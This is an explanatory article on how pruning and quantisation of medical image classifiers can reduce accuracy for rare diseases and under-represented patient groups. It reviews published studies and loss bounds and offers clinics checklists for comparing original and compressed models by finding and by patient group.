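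Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to chest X-rays in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* "Long-tailed" means that a few findings are common and many are rare, and "multi-label" means that one image can show several findings. They used a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 112,120 X-rays and 20 classes, and MIMIC-CXR, with 257,018 X-rays and 19 classes. The training sets had fewer than 100 examples of the rarest class and more than 70,000 of the most common. No patient appeared in both the training and the test set.

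The researchers trained ResNet-50 thirty times on each collection, starting from weights trained on everyday photographs. They then set the smallest weights across the whole network to zero, at sparsities from 0 to 95% in steps of five percentage points.

Mean AP first fell significantly at 65% sparsity on the NIH images and at 60% on MIMIC-CXR, and it dropped steeply at higher sparsities. More than half of the weights were smaller than 0.01, which helps explain why so much pruning had little effect on mean AP. But mean AP is averaged over 19 or 20 classes, so AP for one class could have fallen a lot at lower sparsities without changing the mean much.

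To see each disease separately, they calculated the relative change in AP for every model and took the median of the 30 results:

relative change = (AP after pruning − AP before) / AP before

A fall from 0.10 to 0.08 is a change of −20%. Holste and colleagues plotted the median against sparsity and called the result a forgettability curve. They compared these curves with how often each disease appeared in the training set, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

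| Compared with disease frequency | NIH | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sparsity at which AP had fallen by 20% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Relative change in AP at 95% sparsity | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Rare diseases tended to start losing AP at lower sparsities and to lose more of it at 95% sparsity. All four correlations are statistically significant. On the NIH images, a disease's frequency only moderately predicted the sparsity at which the loss began, so a clinic can't assume that compression won't lower AP for its common diseases.

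The figures for the rarest diseases are also the least certain. A disease with 100 training images would have only about 29 test images, since the test set was 20% of the data and the training set 70%. Training 30 models averages out differences between training runs, but every model is tested on the same images.

### Diseases that occur together

Holste and colleagues also compared the curves of each pair of NIH classes, taking the average squared difference as a measure of dissimilarity. Pairs with very different frequencies had more dissimilar curves (correlation 0.64), while pairs that often appeared in the same patient had more similar ones (−0.47). They combined both effects in a fitted formula:

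dissimilarity = 0.27 + 0.21D − 0.05S − 0.31DS

D is the difference between the logarithms of the two frequencies. S is the fourth root of the overlap, which is the share of images with either disease that show both. The last term makes frequency matter less when diseases overlap. Each extra unit of D adds 0.21 if the diseases never occur together, and nothing when S is about 0.68, an overlap of about a fifth.

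For example, emphysema and pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs) differ nearly eightfold in frequency. From frequency alone, the researchers would have expected a dissimilarity of about 0.58. The actual value was 0.18, although only about 2% of the images with either disease showed both. The formula gives 0.45, so it explains only part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.18.

The study does not establish why overlap matters. Perhaps a network detects some rare findings partly through the common ones that accompany them, and still recognizes the common ones after pruning. If so, the pruned network would miss the rare finding more often in patients who have only that finding than its average AP suggests. A clinic with enough cases can check this by calculating sensitivity separately for those patients.

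### Which X-rays change, and what radiologists made of them

Each image has 20 scores instead of a single answer, so Holste and colleagues defined disagreement differently. For each NIH test image, they averaged the scores of the 30 original models, did the same for the 30 models at 90% sparsity, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of 20 average scores. They counted the 5% of images with the lowest correlation as disagreement images.

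The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among these images as among the rest, and images with four or more diseases were 3.2 times as common.

The definition has weaknesses for clinical use. It always selects 5% of the images, whether pruning changed almost nothing or almost everything. If pruning halved all 20 of a patient's scores, the correlation would be 1, even if the patient was no longer referred. A healthy patient could have a low correlation because 20 tiny scores changed order, with no effect on any decision. The comparison also used 90% sparsity, far beyond the point where mean AP had collapsed, so it describes a model that no clinic should consider.

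Six radiologists then each rated 40 X-rays, half of them disagreement images. The ratings of disagreement images and other images did not differ significantly on label noise, image quality or diagnosis difficulty. This is reported in the results section, but the abstract omits it and states that radiologists perceived the disagreement images as having "more label noise, lower image quality, and higher diagnosis difficulty".

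| Radiologists' rating | Disagreement images (120) | Other images (120) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully agreed with the recorded diagnosis | 55% | 57.5% | 0.35 |
| Image quality, 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of diagnosis, 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The first row shows a difference of three X-rays. Confirming that difference, if it is real, would take about 6,000 images in each group, so the study leaves open whether the images that pruning affects look unusual to a radiologist. A bigger concern for anyone testing a classifier is that the radiologists did not fully agree with the recorded diagnoses on more than 40% of the X-rays in either group.

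Holste and colleagues tested one pruning method on one network design, and say that other methods or designs might protect rare classes better. They did not test quantisation, retrain the networks after pruning, or report results by age, sex or other patient group. They also set no threshold, so a clinic cannot work out from the study how many patients with a rare disease a compressed model would miss.

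### Is rarity the cause?

A disease can be both rare and hard to see, so a correlation with frequency can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty. Paganini (2020) tried to separate them in *Prune Responsibly*, using 120,906 pruned networks trained on small images such as digits, letters and clothing. She fitted a formula that predicts accuracy in each class from the sparsity, the class's accuracy before pruning, its share of the training images and its visual complexity. After pruning, accuracy was lower for classes with fewer training images and for more complex classes, even when the formula accounted for their original accuracy.

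Compression can also reduce accuracy on classes that are not rare. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested pruning on collections with the same number of images in every class. Heavy pruning made classes with below-average accuracy fall further behind the overall accuracy, while moderate pruning narrowed the gaps. A common disease that the original model detects poorly therefore deserves as much attention as a rare one.

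Even results for each class can hide large losses for individual people. In one of Paganini's experiments, extreme pruning reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from about 97% to 78%. Three groups of writers lost similar amounts, but accuracy for one writer fell from 100% to 47.7%. Accuracy tended to fall more for people whose digits slanted more.

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) found no special link in text between a topic's rarity and disagreement between the original and pruned models. The study pruned two kinds of language model, again with 30 models per setting. In documents with several topics, the models disagreed on rare and common topics alike, roughly in proportion to how often each topic occurred, except for the most common ones. Text may behave differently from X-rays, but the study also defined disagreement differently. It counted a document if most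 of the pruned models changed their answer on even one topic, and it criticised the fixed 5% rule because that rule can leave out documents on which the models disagree.

Their rule can flag many cases when there are many labels. With 54 topics, pruning only 20% of the weights produced disagreement on 21% to 41% of the documents, depending on the model and pruning method. A clinic that listed every X-ray on which any of 20 findings changed could have more images than its radiologists have time to read.

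### Quantisation and newer networks

Disease-by-disease comparisons of original and INT8 chest X-ray classifiers are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from everyday photographs. When Yuan and colleagues reduced the compact network MobileNetV2 from 8 to 6 bits, its average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.2%. Accuracy in one class fell from 94.0% to 85.6%, while another class improved from 62.0% to 65.7%. More elaborate rounding methods brought the 6-bit average back to about 72%, but one class remained at 67% to 69%, compared with 74.1% at 8 bits.

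Chen, Yeh and Yang (2026) studied quantisation with rare classes in *Toward Multi-Domain and Long-Tailed Quantization via Feature Alignment and Scaling*. They made some classes of CIFAR-10 up to 200 times as common as others and quantised networks to 4 and 2 bits. They report that accuracy drops more steeply for rare classes, and note that few other studies have examined this. With one existing 4-bit method, average accuracy was 79.8% when the most common class was 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and 60.0% when it was 200 times as frequent. However, the tables don't show how much of that gap comes from quantisation, because they omit the accuracy of the unquantised networks, which would also do worse with fewer examples.

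Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4. In *OrdPrune-KD*, Yan, Liang and Xia (2026) used a newer network, EfficientNet-B4, for this grading and removed about half its weights by ordinary pruning of whole filters. The usual overall score, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with the doctors' grades and penalises large errors more than small ones. It rose slightly, from 0.903 to 0.907, but sensitivity for the two most severe grades fell from 60% to 58%.

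That result is weak on its own, because the loss may be a single patient. All the sensitivities in this comparison are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 severe cases. The more useful finding is that a pruning method designed to protect the differences between neighbouring grades reached 72% sensitivity for severe cases at the same model size, with a kappa of 0.908. That sensitivity was 14 points higher than the other compressed model's, although their overall scores were almost the same.

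### A checklist for a clinic

Because a clinic has one original and one compressed model instead of 30 of each, it can find out how compression changed its own patients' results, but not how pruning or quantisation affects detection of a disease in general.

1. **Report every disease separately.** For each finding, record the number of test patients who have it, and the AP, sensitivity and specificity of both models at the threshold the clinic will use. Record the cases lost and gained too, as in the hernia example, and sort the table with the rarest finding first.

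2. **Say when there are too few cases to judge.** If the compressed model keeps all 28 cases of a disease that the original found, the true loss could still be about 10%. The clinic can look for more cases in its archive or in those of other hospitals. If it can't find enough, it can keep the original model for that finding or leave the finding to a radiologist.

3. **Don't rely on p-values to find the damaged diseases.** The hernia result, with five cases lost and one gained, has p = 0.22 in McNemar's test despite a 20-point fall. Meanwhile, if 20 independent findings are tested at the 0.05 limit, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. A large fall in a rare disease is a reason to collect more cases, whatever the p-value.

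4. **List the images on which the models disagree.** With two models and fixed thresholds, these are simply the flips, listed by finding. The clinic should also compare how often each rare disease appears in the list and in the whole test set.

5. **Have experts read a sample.** Radiologists should read every lost case of a rare or urgent disease and a random sample of the other flips. They should also read some images on which the models agreed, without knowing which images are which or what either model answered. They can then judge whether the recorded diagnosis is right, whether the image is good enough and how much harm a miss would cause. To detect a difference as large as the one in wrong labels that Hooker and colleagues' volunteers reported (20% against 9%), the sample needs about 160 images in each group.

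If the radiologists correct a diagnosis, the clinic should recalculate the lost and gained cases. Correcting diagnoses only where the two models disagree is nearly enough to compare them, because a wrong diagnosis on an image where they agree affects both equally. It isn't enough to measure either model's sensitivity, which also depends on the cases both models missed.

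## Why small groups can lose more

Rare diseases on chest X-rays tended to lose more from pruning than common ones did. Patient groups that supplied few training images may also lose more, and researchers have derived a formula that helps explain why. The formula applies to almost any classifier, but the researchers tested it on photographs of faces and objects and images of digits, not on medical images.

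### Excess loss

For a patient who has the disease, the loss is −ln(p), so a fall in the score p from 0.80 to 0.60 raises it from 0.22 to 0.51. A group's excess loss is the rise in its average loss when the compressed model replaces the original:

excess loss = average loss with the compressed model − average loss with the original

Suppose compression raises the average loss from 0.20 to 0.26 among patients under 50 and from 0.10 to 0.11 among older patients. The excess losses are 0.06 and 0.01, so the gap between them is 0.05. This gap includes only the loss that compression added, not the original model's higher loss for younger patients.

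*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Understanding the Unfairness in Network Quantization* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) both measure unfairness by the largest such gap between any two groups.

### From an error in the weights to a rise in the loss

It is easiest to start with a single weight. If compression moves the weight by a small amount e, the group's average loss changes by approximately

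slope × e + ½ × curvature × e²

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and the curvature is how fast the slope itself changes. This is a second-order Taylor expansion, which leaves out a remainder that is tiny when e is small. In the earlier example, rounding moved a weight by at most 0.002 at 8 bits and 0.036 at 4 bits. With a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 10, the loss would rise by about 0.001 at 8 bits and 0.024 at 4 bits.

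A network has millions of weights, so the slopes form a list, the gradient g, and the weight errors form another list of the same length, e. The first term becomes the sum of each slope multiplied by its matching error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖g‖ × ‖e‖, where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. The sum reaches that limit only if the errors are exactly proportional to the slopes.

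The curvature becomes a square table called the Hessian matrix, which records how each slope changes when each weight moves. Its largest eigenvalue, λ, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply. The second term therefore can't exceed ½λ‖e‖², and the two limits together give

excess loss ≤ ‖g‖ ‖e‖ + ½ λ ‖e‖² + remainder

Tran and colleagues prove this bound for pruning. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which changes it by its full magnitude, so ‖e‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the deleted weights. Each further deletion increases ‖e‖, so the bound rises with sparsity.

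All patients share the same network, so ‖e‖ is the same for every group. The gradient and the curvature differ, because each group's values come from its own images. Some invented values show how this matters:

| | ‖g‖ | λ | Limit when ‖e‖ = 0.1 | Limit when ‖e‖ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Small group | 0.9 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Doubling the weight error widens the difference between the two limits from 0.12 to 0.32.

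### Why few images mean a steeper loss

Training lowers the average loss over all images, so a group with many images has more influence on the weights. Suppose that 900 training images come from one group and 100 from another. Training can make no further progress when the slopes of the total loss cancel out:

900 × g<sub>large</sub> + 100 × g<sub>small</sub> = 0

The small group's gradient is then nine times as long as the large group's and points the opposite way. Moving the weights against the small group's gradient would quickly lower that group's loss, but it would raise the large group's loss, and the average would not improve.

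The same equation helps explain why overall results can look unchanged after compression. To a first approximation, a weight error that raises the small group's loss by 0.09 lowers the large group's by 0.01, and the average loss over all 1,000 images does not change.

With three or more groups, a smaller group does not always have a larger gradient, because only the weighted sum of all the gradients has to be zero. For this case, Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of a group's gradient, and this limit rises as the group gets smaller.

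The curvature depends partly on how sure the network is. For a classifier with two possible answers, Tran and colleagues prove that the curvature, λ, has an upper limit made of two parts. One part contains p(1 − p), where p is the network's score. This product is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. The other part grows with the network's error. A network is usually less certain about kinds of images it has rarely seen, so a small group tends to have more scores near 0.5, more errors and a higher limit on its curvature.

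Tran and colleagues checked this on UTK-Face, a dataset of face photographs, using ResNet-18 networks that classified each person's ethnicity. The White category made up 42% of the images, and a catch-all category, Others, made up 7%. The larger groups had smaller gradients. As the researchers pruned more weights, accuracy for White stayed level and rose slightly at high sparsity, while accuracy for Others dropped sharply. Groups with larger gradients also had greater curvature, so these experiments can't show which of the two caused the loss of accuracy.

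### The bound for rounded weights

Liu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to quantisation. If s is the rounding step, each of the n weights moves by at most s/2, so ‖e‖ is at most √n × s/2. They also replace λ with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and can't be smaller than the largest one unless some are negative. The bound should then be

excess loss ≤ ½ √n s ‖g‖ + ⅛ n s² × trace + remainder

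The published formula has s² in the first term and s⁴ in the second, apparently because the proof multiplies by the step s twice. This must be wrong, because it would limit the rounding error to s²/2. With the 4-bit step of 0.0714 from the earlier example, that limit is 0.0026, but rounding the weight 0.031 to zero gave an error of 0.031. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison between groups, since s is the same for all of them.

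The step grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. By the usual formula, it is 127/7, or about 18, times as large at 4 bits as at 8. The first term of the corrected bound therefore becomes about 18 times as large, and the second about 330 times. Liu and colleagues use the same formula but describe the step as inversely proportional to the number of bits, which would make it only twice as large at 4 bits.

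They tested this on UTK-Face, FER2013 (facial expressions), and two datasets with about the same number of training images in every class, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). They rounded only the weights and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The table gives the largest gap in excess loss between any two groups, multiplied by 100 as in the paper, so 18.8 means that one group's loss rose by 0.188 more than another's.

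| Images and network | Post-training, 8 bits | Post-training, 4 bits | Quantisation-aware, 8 bits | Quantisation-aware, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTK-Face, ResNet-50 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 6.0 | 25.4 |
| UTK-Face, VGG-19 | 12.4 | 54.6 | 18.9 | 84.1 |
| FER2013, ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.9 | 44.4 |
| FER2013, VGG-19 | 1.5 | 50.7 | 2.9 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

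The gaps on the face images were much larger at 4 bits than at 8, while those on the balanced collections hardly changed. This fits the argument about group size, but the balanced collections also had easier images and were classified by a different network. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST until the largest classes had 16 times as many as the smallest. The small classes then lost accuracy faster than the large ones as the number of bits fell.

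### Does quantisation-aware training help or hurt?

Quantisation-aware training usually preserves overall accuracy better than rounding a finished model. But when Liu and colleagues compared the two methods at 16, 8 and 4 bits, quantisation-aware training produced a larger gap between groups in 17 of 18 comparisons and an equal gap in the other. On UTK-Face, accuracy for the Others group fell from 42% with 32-bit numbers to 7% after quantisation-aware training at 4 bits, while accuracy for the White group barely fell.

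Their explanation is that the bound for quantisation-aware training has extra terms, which multiply the gradient by the curvature. This is weak support, since a higher bound doesn't imply a higher loss. In the proof, each training step also starts from the rounded weights, whereas the usual procedure keeps and updates an unrounded copy. Part of the extra loss in the bound therefore comes from a rounding error that the usual procedure would not add.

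Bellam and Kim (2025) found the opposite in *Explaining How Quantization Disparately Skews a Model*. They also used UTK-Face, with a ResNet-18 model, but quantisation-aware training by itself narrowed the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. At many precisions it worked better alone than combined with rebalanced training images and a heavier weight on errors for the "Others" group.

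Bellam and Kim compared groups by accuracy after quantisation, which includes any gap the original model already had, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the added loss. Bellam and Kim also kept the first and last layers at 8 bits and used a method that stops weights from switching back and forth between two rounding levels. It isn't clear which of these differences matters, so a manufacturer that uses quantisation-aware training to protect small groups should measure each group's results before and after it.

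Bellam and Kim also examined how ordinary post-training quantisation changed the network's weights and logits. The network gives each face five logits, one per ethnic category, and picks the category with the highest. As the number of bits fell, rounding set more weights to zero, the variance of the five logits shrank, and the probabilities moved closer together. The logits for faces in the Others category had the smallest variance, which suggests that a smaller error was enough to change the network's prediction for those faces. These logits also changed the most relative to one another, and this group ended up with the highest loss.

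### Faces by age and sex

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) compared error rates across sex and age groups, which were not the classes the network predicted. They trained ResNet-18 to classify whether people had blond hair in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled by sex and age. They trained 30 models at each compression level and averaged the error rates over 10 of them. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%.

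| Faces | Error, original | Error, 95% pruned | Relative rise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.30% | 6.61% | 24.6% | 1.31 |
| Young | 5.17% | 6.23% | 20.6% | 1.06 |
| Not young | 5.73% | 7.78% | 35.8% | 2.05 |
| Male | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% | 0.58 |
| Not male | 7.15% | 8.92% | 24.7% | 1.77 |
| Male and young | 2.28% | 2.47% | 8.0% | 0.19 |
| Male and not young | 2.50% | 3.73% | 49.1% | 1.23 |

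The error rate for faces labelled "not young" rose by about twice as many percentage points as the rate for "young" faces. The study has no usable figures for women by age, because the published table's columns for young and not-young women repeat the figures for all young and all not-young faces. The repeated figures must be a copying mistake. Young men had an error rate of 2.28%, lower than the 5.17% for all young people, so the rate for young women has to be above 5.17%.

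Whether men or women fared worse after compression depends on which error one counts. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images and blond women 14%. Among people who were not blond, the share wrongly labelled blond rose by 50% for men and 6% for women in relative terms, a difference that Hooker and colleagues emphasise, or by 0.46 and 0.27 points. But among blond people, the share that the network missed rose by 5.3 points for men (from 62.7% to 67.9%) and 7.7 points for women (from 19.1% to 26.8%), so sensitivity fell more in the more common group.

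Quantisation changed far fewer results than pruning. The two 8-bit methods produced 404 and 414 disagreement images (defined as in the ImageNet study), compared with 5,057 for pruning at 95% sparsity. Both 8-bit methods had an accuracy of 94.65%. Hooker and colleagues published error rates by age and sex only for the pruned models, so the study doesn't show whether the few changes at 8 bits mainly affected one group.

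### What the bound leaves open

The actual loss may be far below the bound. The bound's first term is calculated as if every rounding error raised the loss, but rounding moves some weights up and others down without regard to the slopes, so most of the effects cancel. If the errors are independent, the first term for a network with 25.6 million weights, such as ResNet-50, is typically nearly 9,000 times smaller than its limit, and it is as likely to lower a group's loss as to raise it.

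The second term doesn't cancel, because at a minimum of the loss a move in either direction raises it. With independent errors its average is s² × trace/24, so curvature is probably the better warning sign for rounding. This average still overstates how much the gaps grew in practice. It would be about 330 times as large at 4 bits as at 8, while the gap for ResNet-50 on UTK-Face was 5 times as large.

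The loss is also an imperfect guide to screening results. If a sick patient's score falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.50, but the patient stays above a threshold of 0.5. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss by only 0.04, but the patient is no longer referred. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) therefore compare how many points of accuracy each group loses. After they pruned 92.5% of a network's weights and retrained it on UTK-Face, the accuracy losses of the most and least affected groups (defined by race and sex) differed by 34.2 points on the training images and 8.8 on new ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the difference was 3.7 points on the training images and 26.2 on new ones. The equation showing that a small group has a long gradient applies only to the training images, so it can't predict what happens to new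 patients.

Group size is only one cause. Bellam and Kim trained a network on about the same number of photographs from each ethnic group. By the end of training, it was equally accurate on every group's training images, but it still did poorly on new images of the group labeled "Others". They attribute this to the group's more varied and complex faces.

A detail in the work of Liu and colleagues makes the same point. They added altered copies of photographs until each group had 8,108 training images, up from 1,351 for Others. When they covered a patch of varying size in each copy, the 4-bit gap for post-training quantisation fell from 18.8 to 1.7. When the patch was always 3 pixels wide, so that the copies were nearly identical to the originals, the gap stayed at 18.8, although the groups were equally large. More varied images helped, and larger numbers alone did not. (With the varied patches,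 the accuracy of the uncompressed network for Others also rose from 42% to 83%, which is a surprisingly large gain from copies of the same 1,351 photographs, so someone should repeat the experiment before a clinic relies on it.)

Heavy pruning doesn't always increase bias either. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) also pruned ResNet-18 networks on CelebA, but the networks' average accuracy rose slightly, from 90.4% to 91.3% at 95% sparsity. The paper measured bias amplification, which is a group's share of the people the model labels with a feature, minus its share of the people who have it. If men make up 60% of people with a big nose but 66% of those the model labels that way, the amplification is 0.06. Amplification increased only slightly between 90% and 95% sparsity and more clearly above that.

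Three choices by Iofinova and colleagues seem to have helped. They trained each network on all 40 features in the collection together, removed the smallest weights across the whole network instead of a fixed share in each layer, and trained for a long time (100 passes through the images). Hooker and colleagues trained on one feature, for 10,000 steps of 256 images. When Iofinova and colleagues trained on a single feature, bias hardly grew with pruning, but the unpruned networks were already about as biased as the jointly trained ones with 99.5% of their weights removed.

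Their measure can miss harm that an error rate would show. If a pruned model overlooks ten men who have a feature and wrongly assigns it to ten other men, twenty more men have a wrong result, but the bias amplification stays the same.

Before pruning, the study's jointly trained networks gave the less common answer, which in screening is the disease, 90% as often as it was true. At 99.5% sparsity, they gave it 81% as often. Setting a new threshold for each feature, the same for all groups, reduced bias amplification at every sparsity and nearly removed it at sparsities up to 90%.

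In *The Effect of Model Compression on Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Stoychev (2022) found that compression seemed to amplify existing gender bias on one of two sets of photographs, but did not seem to widen the gaps by gender, race or age on the other.

### From faces to patients

In the ethnicity experiments on UTK-Face, the groups are also the classes the network predicts. A network that stops recognising the Others group has therefore lost a rare class, which is closer to missing a rare disease than to losing accuracy among patients under 40. Patients under 40 can have any diagnosis, and most of what the network learned from older patients may apply to them too. Tran and colleagues ran one experiment in which the groups were not the classes. The network predicted ethnicity, and they compared its accuracy across nine age bands. The gap between the best and worst age bands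 fell from 17.9 points with 30% of the weights pruned to 13.4 points with 90% pruned.

A network can treat patient groups differently only to the extent that it can recognise them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports how well trained networks identified the patient's group in eleven combinations of medical image collection and patient attribute, with AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986. If a group is easy to recognise, a network may use some weights mainly for that group, and pruning could remove them, whereas a group that is hard to recognise shares nearly all the weights with the others. This is a plausible extension of the argument, but the study did not test compression.

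Classifiers often perform worse for small patient groups even before compression. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an uncompressed chest X-ray classifier that did best for patients aged 40 to 64 on three large collections, with AUCs of 0.883, 0.938 and 0.966. Results were worse for younger and older patients, who were under-represented in the training images, although older patients' X-rays may also be harder to read. Larger errors tend to go with larger gradients, so under the theory these patients would be at risk from compression.

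The theory also has two gaps that matter in a clinic. First, Liu and colleagues and Bellam and Kim rounded only the weights, and the bound doesn't cover the clipping of internal signals. Clipping could harm a group missing from the images used to set the clipping range, even if the group's gradient and curvature were small. Second, the curvature depends on p(1 − p), which is largest for scores near 0.5, but a screening threshold may be 0.05. A patient with a score of 0.06 adds little to the group's curvature, yet a small change in the score can reverse the screening result.

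A clinic can calculate each group's excess loss without gradients or Hessians, using the original and compressed models' scores on patients with known diagnoses. It should calculate the loss separately for people with and without the disease. For example, a group of 1,000 women under 50 might include 20 with cancer. If compression raises the average loss by 0.5 among those 20 and lowers it by 0.01 among the other 980, the excess loss for the whole group is 0.0002, which looks harmless. But the increase of 0.5 means that a typical score among the women with cancer has fallen by about 40%, for example from 0.10 to 0.06.

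## Checking results by age and other patient groups

A group's excess loss can signal a problem, but a patient's result depends on whether the model's score passes a threshold, so the clinic also needs each group's sensitivity, specificity and probability calibration under the original and compressed models. The clinic should decide how to compare the models before anyone sees the results, because an analyst who checks enough groups will find one that seems worse off by chance.

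1. Write down the groups, the measures and the largest acceptable loss.
2. Run the original model on the test patients and record each group's results at the clinic's threshold, with the numbers of people with and without the disease.
3. Run the converted file on the same patients at the same threshold, and count the lost and gained results in each group.
4. Calculate each group's change with a range of plausible values, then compare the changes between groups.
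5. Look for the cause of any large loss before changing a threshold or retraining.

### Choosing the groups

Almost any screening programme can compare results by age band, sex and scanner model. Mammography programmes should add breast density, and those that use skin photographs should add skin tone.

Breast density is the share of glandular and fibrous tissue. This tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so it can hide them. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, trained three networks to tell malignant from benign findings in CBIS-DDSM, the mammogram collection that Kotla and Gomez used. Their average AUC was 0.755 for dense breasts and 0.820 for the others. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps* studied another mammogram classifier and found that the second-densest of four categories raised the risk of a false positive 1.9-fold and the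 densest 2.5-fold. Race and age did not significantly predict false positives in the same analysis.

*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* tested the 11 best models from an international competition on 28,278 screening mammograms. Scanner settings were also associated with the sensitivity and specificity of both the models and the radiologists, with differences of up to 10 percentage points.

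In *Mamadino*, Santeramo, Zubarev and Jug (2026) evaluated a model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next three years. They chose the age, ethnicity and scanner groups in advance and reported an AUC only for groups that were large enough. At one test site, hardly any records included ethnicity, so they could not compare ethnic groups there.

Such gaps in the records are common. In the test set of VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam, only 49% of the images had a usable record of the patient's sex and 69% had no recorded age, according to *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). A clinic should count patients with missing age or sex as a separate group so that the check still includes them.

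### The gap that was already there

Suppose a clinic tests both models on 800 women with breast cancer, 200 of them under 50. The numbers are invented.

| Women with cancer | Original model finds | Compressed model finds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 (200 women) | 156 (78%) | 140 (70%) | −8 points |
| 50 and over (600 women) | 528 (88%) | 522 (87%) | −1 point |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 17 points | +7 points |

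The 10-point gap existed before compression, which added the other 7 points. An analyst who tested only the compressed model would see a 17-point gap and might blame compression for all of it. Overall sensitivity fell from 85.5% to 82.8%, but the overall numbers don't show that most of the loss was among the younger women.

The gap between the groups can also shrink when results get worse for both. If the compressed model found 77% of cancers in the younger women and 80% in the older ones, the gap would shrink from 10 points to 3, but the model would find fewer cancers in both groups. The clinic should therefore check each group's change before the gap.

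The added gap needs its own range of plausible values. Suppose that among the younger women, the compressed model misses 22 cancers the original caught and catches 6 the original missed, and that among the older women these counts are 21 and 15. The paired formula from the earlier comparison gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the younger women's change and 1.0 point for the older women's. Because the groups contain different women, the standard error of the difference between the two changes is √(2.6² + 1.0²), or 2.8 points, and the added gap is plausibly anywhere from 1.5 to 12.5 points.

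In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) made this separation for a different change to the imaging process. They added noise to chest X-rays and MRI scans, used AI to reconstruct clean images, and gave these to diagnostic models trained on the originals. They measured the largest difference between groups in either sensitivity or false alarm rate. On the original images, this difference averaged 0.17 for age, 0.07 for race and 0.05 for sex.

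Reconstruction barely changed the average AUC on chest X-rays, but it changed some of the gaps between patient groups. Across 36 combinations of finding and reconstruction method, the sex gap rose significantly in eight and fell significantly in none. The age gap rose in four and fell in eight. The median rise in the sex gap over all tasks was 24%, or about 0.01 on an average gap of 0.05. Most of the added gaps were small compared with those that existed before reconstruction, though a few reached about 0.05. Compression may have different effects, but the same method could measure them.

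Comparing two models on the same patients also simplifies the analysis. In Jaheen's collection, 59% of the malignant findings in dense breasts were calcifications, against 32% in other breasts. Such differences can explain part of a gap between groups that the compressed model inherits from the original, but they cannot by themselves change sensitivity after compression, because both models are tested on the same findings. They may still explain why one group lost more sensitivity than another, if compression harms the detection of calcifications more than that of masses.

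### Why age needs particular care

The frequency of disease changes with age, and so do the appearance of the images and the other illnesses that patients have.

Suppose 0.3% of women in their forties and 1.2% of women in their seventies have breast cancer, and a model has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. For each cancer it finds, it raises 39 false alarms among the younger women and 10 among the older ones. Losing one point of specificity therefore leads to far more additional follow-up tests per cancer found among the younger women. To test the model on the same number of cancers in each group, the clinic also has to screen four times as many younger women.

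Networks can often recognise a patient's group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that the internal features of disease classifiers contain information about age in chest X-rays, retinal images and photographs of the skin. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2024) announced a study of nearly 5,000 screening mammograms in which age and race influenced an approved algorithm's false positives. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the study's researchers were surprised that the risk scores rose with age, because the algorithm used only the images and radiologists cannot easily guess a woman's age from a mammogram.

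Age can also explain differences between groups that are not defined by age. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared patients with different types of health insurance at two American hospitals. Within hospitals, the AUC differed significantly between insurance types for 59 of 117 chest X-ray models. But 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% in the Medicaid group. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, none of the AUC differences remained significant. A clinic that finds a gap between two groups should check whether the gap persists within age bands.

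Uncompressed chest X-ray classifiers often do worse for patients under 40.

| Classifier | AUC under 40 | AUC in the next age band |
|---|---|---|
| Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025), in *CLARiTy* | 0.749 | 0.805 (ages 40–59) |
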